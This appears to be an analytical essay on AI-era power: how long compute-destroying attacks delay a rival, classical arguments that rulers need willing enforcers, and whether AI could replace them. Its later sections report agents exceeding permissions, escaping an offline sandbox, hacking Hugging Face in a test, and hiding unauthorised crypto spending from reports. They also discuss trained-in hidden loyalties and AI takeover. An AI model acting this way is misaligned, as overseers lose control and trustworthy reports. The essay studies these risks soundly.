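Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. g is hard to measure because developers rarely train two models that differ only in their methods. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

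| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1/10 survives | 1/100 survives | 1/1000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

An attack on a rival's compute gets less worthwhile as it becomes more thorough. If the rival's compute grows 3-fold a year, destroying the first 90% delays it by 2.1 years, and destroying 90% of what is left adds another 2.1 years each time. The last chips are probably the hardest to find, since they will include any the rival had hidden.

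In the earlier example of repeated attacks, the break-even delay was about six years. The main estimates fall on either side of that, so the leader would narrowly prefer to attack again at 3-fold but should make a deal at 6-fold. The six years came from invented costs and odds, so it is a coincidence that the estimates fall close to it. But the example does show that people could agree about everything else and still disagree about using force because of one badly measured number.

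A rival that could buy chips would recover sooner. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about 5-fold a year. If a rival left with a thousandth of its compute grew it that fast, while efficiency improved 3-fold a year, it would make up the loss in about two and a half years. Chips also improve, so a given sum buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year.

But buying chips might be impossible. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and equipment. A new manufacturing process has usually taken decades to mature. If the leader or its allies controlled those factories and refused to sell, a rival might have to rely on efficiency and smuggling for a long time. The leader could do this without attacking anyone, though it would have to keep up its export controls. If the factories were on the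 rival's territory, the leader would have to destroy them or lose its advantage within a few years.

After 6.3 years, the rival would have only what it had on the day of the attack, so none of these figures is the time it would need to catch up with the leader. The leader would have kept all its chips and could use the same better methods, so it would still have a thousand times as much compute even if it had bought no new chips.

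### Why efficiency might improve more slowly

The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the usual rate after the attack, which it might not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They then tried to find out where the improvement came from by training small models and removing one innovation at a time.

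Most of the tested innovations made little difference. Together, those innovations produced less than a 10-fold improvement, and others from published research added less than another 10-fold. The total gain at small scale was therefore below 100-fold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The main one was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2017 and got a difference of about 77 times. They estimate that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data explain 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale,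 that they could account for at 2023 levels of compute.

If they are right, a rival with a thousandth of its old compute could gain less from some known methods, because it would be training smaller models. It might also find new gains more slowly, because past progress may have depended on compute budgets that were growing about fourfold a year. It would also have fewer chips for experiments.

At 1.5-fold a year, a rival cut to a thousandth of its compute would take 17 years to recover, but that estimate is probably too pessimistic. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the estimates for large models are extrapolated from them. Even a thousandth of a leading developer's compute could train a far larger model. The rival would also keep every method discovered before the attack, and Barnett considers this kind of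 progress almost impossible to reverse.

The surviving models could also help with the research. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve efficiency just by running, without any large training run. A rival with a few thousand chips and a copy of such a model might make progress much faster than human researchers have. It would still need to test the model's ideas, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests can miss what matters at large scale. Whether many AI models doing research could make up for a shortage of chips is probably the largest uncertainty in these estimates, and the historical cases offer no evidence on it.

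Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as chips. One method he mentions is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people able to advance the field is still fairly small, so this may be possible where governments agree to it. A leader that had stopped coercing its rivals could not make their researchers attend interviews.

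## Whether machines can replace the cooperation that rulers need

A leader that kept coercing its rivals would need people to conduct those interviews, guard the chip factories and carry out the raids. An old argument in political thought holds that no ruler can count on such people forever, so rule by force alone can't last. If that is right, it is a problem for the view that force must continue, because the leader would eventually lose the ability to use it. Some writers on AI think machines could solve this problem by replacing these people.

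### The classical argument

The argument has four premises.

1. A ruler, or a small ruling group, is physically too weak to overpower everyone else.
2. Other people therefore have to apply the force, such as soldiers, police, jailers and tax collectors.
3. The ruler can't force all of these people at once, so enough of them must be willing.
4. They are willing because of what they believe, for example that the ruler has a right to govern, that they do well out of the arrangement, or that everyone else will obey.

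It follows that rule lasts only while enough people go on believing such things.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the governed always have more force, their governors have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume argued that neither fear nor hope of reward can be the foundation of a ruler's power. A tyrant obeyed only from fear would have nobody to frighten people with, since "his bodily force can reach but a small way", and nobody expects favours from a man who has no authority yet. In 193, the emperors' guards murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder, which showed how much their opinion mattered.

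On Hume's argument, a ruler can oppress millions without their consent if the people with the weapons are willing to obey him. Even they needn't like him, because Hume says that power can also rest on the "presumed opinion of others". Suppose that all of a ruler's 100 guards hate him, but each will refuse an order only if he expects at least 30 others to refuse. If they all expect obedience, they all obey. If a rumour convinces them that 30 others are about to refuse, they all refuse and the regime falls the same day. Romania's army changed sides about a day after a crowd in Bucharest first booed Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989.

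Nearly two centuries before Hume, the French writer La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant is protected by a chain of people who profit from the tyranny, not by guards and sentries. Five or six people influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under those, until a large part of the country has something to lose if the tyrant falls. Harry Kurz, who translated La Boétie in 1942, identified his assumption that people can free themselves by an act of will, without violence. That seems too hopeful, because the hundred guards could all wish to be free and still obey.

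La Boétie also observed that people first submit because someone forces them to, while those born later obey without regret because they have known nothing else. A limit on computing power that caused outrage in its first year might seem normal to an engineer who started work in its twentieth. But a country's foreign ministry seems less likely than its population to forget that the country was once independent.

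In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master forever unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. This is partly a moral point. If strength gave a right to rule, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and nobody would have a duty to obey. Machines couldn't change that. But Rousseau was also predicting that no man could stay in power forever by strength alone, and a ruler with enough machines might prove him wrong.

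Hannah Arendt anticipated in *On Violence* (1970) that machines might replace the cooperation rulers need. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which a ruler has only while a group supports him, and violence as the use of implements to multiply one's strength. A gunman can get instant obedience, but she thought no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought robot soldiers could be the one exception, because they might let a single man destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button, without a group's support.

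Thomas Hobbes seems to take the opposite view. As the economists Li, Roland and Xie summarize him, he held that people without institutions will fight, mainly over each other's wealth, unless a sovereign has the "coercive power" to "keep them all in awe". On this view, as in Fearon's commitment problem, consent alone can't sustain an order, which counts against any settlement with rivals that has no enforcer.

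Yet Hobbes, who held that agreements need force behind them, also knew that the enforcer needs willing people. In *Behemoth*, his dialogue on the English civil war, a speaker considers whether an army could make people obey the law, then wonders what would force the army. Hobbes concluded that the power of the mighty rests on what people believe, a premise Hume later relied on, and he wanted the universities to teach people their duty to obey.

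### When people stop cooperating

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan provided the best-known evidence on whether rulers fall when people withdraw their cooperation. In a 2008 article, which they later expanded into the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had major political aims, such as removing a government, driving out an occupier or separating a territory. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if its stated goal was met soon afterwards and the campaign had discernibly contributed. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

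Their explanation fits the classical argument. Peaceful campaigns attracted more people, including friends and relatives of the soldiers and officials the ruler relied on, and campaigns were much more likely to win when security forces changed sides. In Manila in 1986, for example, huge crowds surrounded two military camps where officers had rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos. Troops refused to attack through the crowds, and Marcos left the country within four days.

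The comparison has several weaknesses. People may choose peaceful protest mainly where the government already looks weak or reluctant to shoot, so that weakness or reluctance may explain some of the protests' success. The data may also omit campaigns that the police crushed at the start. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out many campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though crowds had rioted, and that correcting these errors shrinks the advantage of nonviolence. Chenoweth reported in the same year that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with only 8% of violent ones. Nonviolence still had the advantage, but governments seemed to be getting better at surviving both.

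Most of this criticism is about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, which matters little for the leader's prospects. It matters more that almost half of the nonviolent campaigns failed even in the original data. Losing people's cooperation is a serious danger to a ruler, but many rulers survive it, often because their soldiers stay loyal. Every ruler in the data needed human soldiers, so the results can't show what would happen to a ruler who didn't need them.

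### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. Filan's interview with Davidson about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage a coup without AI. An ordinary plotter has to recruit officers, any of whom may refuse or inform on the others, and then convince the rest of the army that resistance is pointless. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts would let a plotter skip most of this.

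Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could replace the cooperation that rulers need. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into its systems, and that loyalty could spread as those systems helped build the ones used by the army and the government. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

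Machines could remove a ruler's need for willing people. The ruler would still be physically weak and need something else to apply force, but it would no longer have to be someone who could refuse. Hume's tyrant could then use force as far as his machines could reach, regardless of what his guards thought. Sudden collapses like Romania's would also be less likely, because a machine built to obey would keep obeying even when others were about to refuse.

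A ruler would need to replace only some of the people he depends on. Suppose he can hold the capital with half the strength of his present force. If the whole force is human, he falls when slightly more than half of it refuses orders. Once machines supply half the strength, he could survive even if every soldier went home. He could also survive strikes and tax revolts if machines did enough of the country's work. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less than others on their citizens' labour, and many have been slow to give citizens a say in how they are governed.

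### What a ruler would still need

Weapons need spare parts and repairs, and data centres need electricity, cooling and new chips. Until robots can do all of this, a few people whom the ruler can't replace might matter as much as an army once did.

Suppose machines maintained by 500 technicians replace 100,000 soldiers. The technicians could organise a strike much more easily than the soldiers could. But a ruler with $10 billion a year for pay could give each technician $20 million, compared with only $100,000 for each soldier, and still afford to have all the technicians watched. In La Boétie's chain of support, the ruler would no longer have the six thousand at the bottom but would keep the six closest to him. Partial automation might therefore reduce the number of people who support the ruler without weakening his support.

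Some of the people a ruler needs may live abroad. Robot police at home can't make a foreign chip supplier deliver, though a ruler with a large enough stock of chips could hold out for a while.

A ruler also needs to know what is going on, and fear makes this harder because people hide their opinions and officials hide their failures. AI can read far more messages than any secret police force, but only what people dare to write. Cameras and sensors can record what people do, so machines would probably be better at detecting a riot than at detecting that a province had stopped believing in the government. A ruler whose machines could put down any riot might not care about that loss of belief.

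The ruler's existing supporters have the strongest reason to object to the machines. A general who helps install an army of machines removes the ruler's main reason to pay him. The ruler can promise to keep rewarding him, but will have little reason to keep that promise once the machines work. This is another commitment problem, and generals who foresaw it might block the machines while they still could. However, the machines would probably arrive a few at a time, each batch with a good reason such as saving soldiers' lives or matching a foreign power, so there may never be an obvious moment to refuse.

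### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI systems depends on those systems to do what he wants. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* thought that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter granted that if an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered the coup, that would be evidence that its makers had succeeded in making it obedient.

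Soldiers have different consciences and breaking points, so part of an army usually stays loyal when another part rebels. Copies of one AI model would share its faults. Keeping many copies protects stored goals against random damage, but if an unusual situation led one armed copy to turn on its owner, the others might well do the same. A ruler could have several different models watch each other, as rulers have long done with rival security services. He would then have to make sure that each was loyal and that they didn't cooperate against him.

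AI companies struggled in 2026 to keep capable agents within their instructions. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted in Mint, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

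Other incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release. In the summer, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In October, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a research agent that had spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

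These agents mostly seem to have been pursuing tasks people had given them, by means those people hadn't allowed. They weren't refusing orders, so the incidents are poor evidence that a machine soldier would decline to fire on a crowd. If anything, they suggest that it might be too eager. That would be a particular problem for a leader that had promised to attack nobody. An AI assigned to prevent rival projects might hack a foreign laboratory on its own initiative and not mention it, and the leader would then have broken its promise without knowing.

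More capable models have not always been more obedient. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in the two areas Jain named. Mint also reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software, though only in simulations. These results cover only a few models from one company, so they don't establish a trend.

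Nobody can tell from a list of incidents how often agents exceed their authority, because the list leaves out the tasks that went as intended. OpenAI also caught Astra's faults in testing and held the model back, which suggests that developers can detect at least some unreliable enforcers before using them. A government that feared a rival might be less willing to wait. Human enforcers also exceed their orders. In 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext for a conquest that their government hadn't ordered. Machines don't have to be perfectly obedient to be more useful to a ruler than soldiers, but a fault shared by every copy could do far more damage than a few officers acting without orders.

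AI companies also disagree about how obedient an AI should be. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its published rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue humanity's benefit on their own. OpenAI says that if it trained them to choose among instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help to anyone, including Anthropic.

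A model that reliably refused certain orders would restore part of the check that human soldiers provided. But a ruler who controlled the training could leave the refusal out, and one who only bought the model might find that it obeyed somebody else. The ruler would then depend on the engineers who train and maintain the machines, much as an emperor depended on his guards. That would give him a reason to automate their work as well, but he would then rely on one generation of AI to make the next one obey him.

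### Ruling at home and restraining rivals

The classical argument is about governing a population, but the leader in the seven-day scenario doesn't govern its rivals. A government needs its own people to work, pay taxes and report crimes, so they can hurt it by stopping. The leader only needs foreign engineers not to build advanced AI, so a strike by those engineers would help it.

Rivals therefore can't defeat this sort of coercion by withdrawing their cooperation, with or without AI. The Israeli pilots who destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor needed no help from Iraqis. The pilots could have refused, but soldiers have usually been more willing to attack a foreign country than a crowd of their neighbours, so refusal has been a weaker check abroad than at home. Campaigns for secession also suggest that withdrawing cooperation is less effective against a government that doesn't need it, since a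 distant government can often manage without a rebellious province. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, none of the nonviolent secession campaigns succeeded, though there were few of them, and fewer than a tenth of the violent ones did.

A leader would need more help if it had to govern its rivals. Britain ruled around 300 million Indians with only about a thousand senior civil servants, because Indians made up nearly all of the lower administration and most of the army. By 1946, Indian sailors had mutinied and British officials doubted whether they could rely on the troops, and Britain left the following year. To search a hostile country for hidden chips, a leader would need local clerks, police and informers, or machines good enough to replace them. Automatic denial would need fewer people, if someone could keep it working.

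Foreign rivals also have organisation and weapons, which most populations lack. Without these, people can rarely use the force that Hume thought the governed had because of their numbers. A rival government may have nuclear missiles, and replacing the leader's soldiers with machines that never refuse orders doesn't make those missiles any less dangerous. Better machines might find and destroy the missiles, but that would be a military advantage, unrelated to whose cooperation the leader needs. AI could therefore make a dictator secure at home while leaving him unable to control a well-armed rival.

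AI enforcers would not make an order less coercive in either case, since a robot that arrests people coerces them as much as a policeman does. They would make coercion easier to continue and could also make a promise to stop harder to believe. In year 5, the rivals of a democratic leader might take some comfort from the number of soldiers, officials and voters who would have to go along with a new attack. If one official could order the attack and machines would carry it out, the rivals would have to rely on that official's word.
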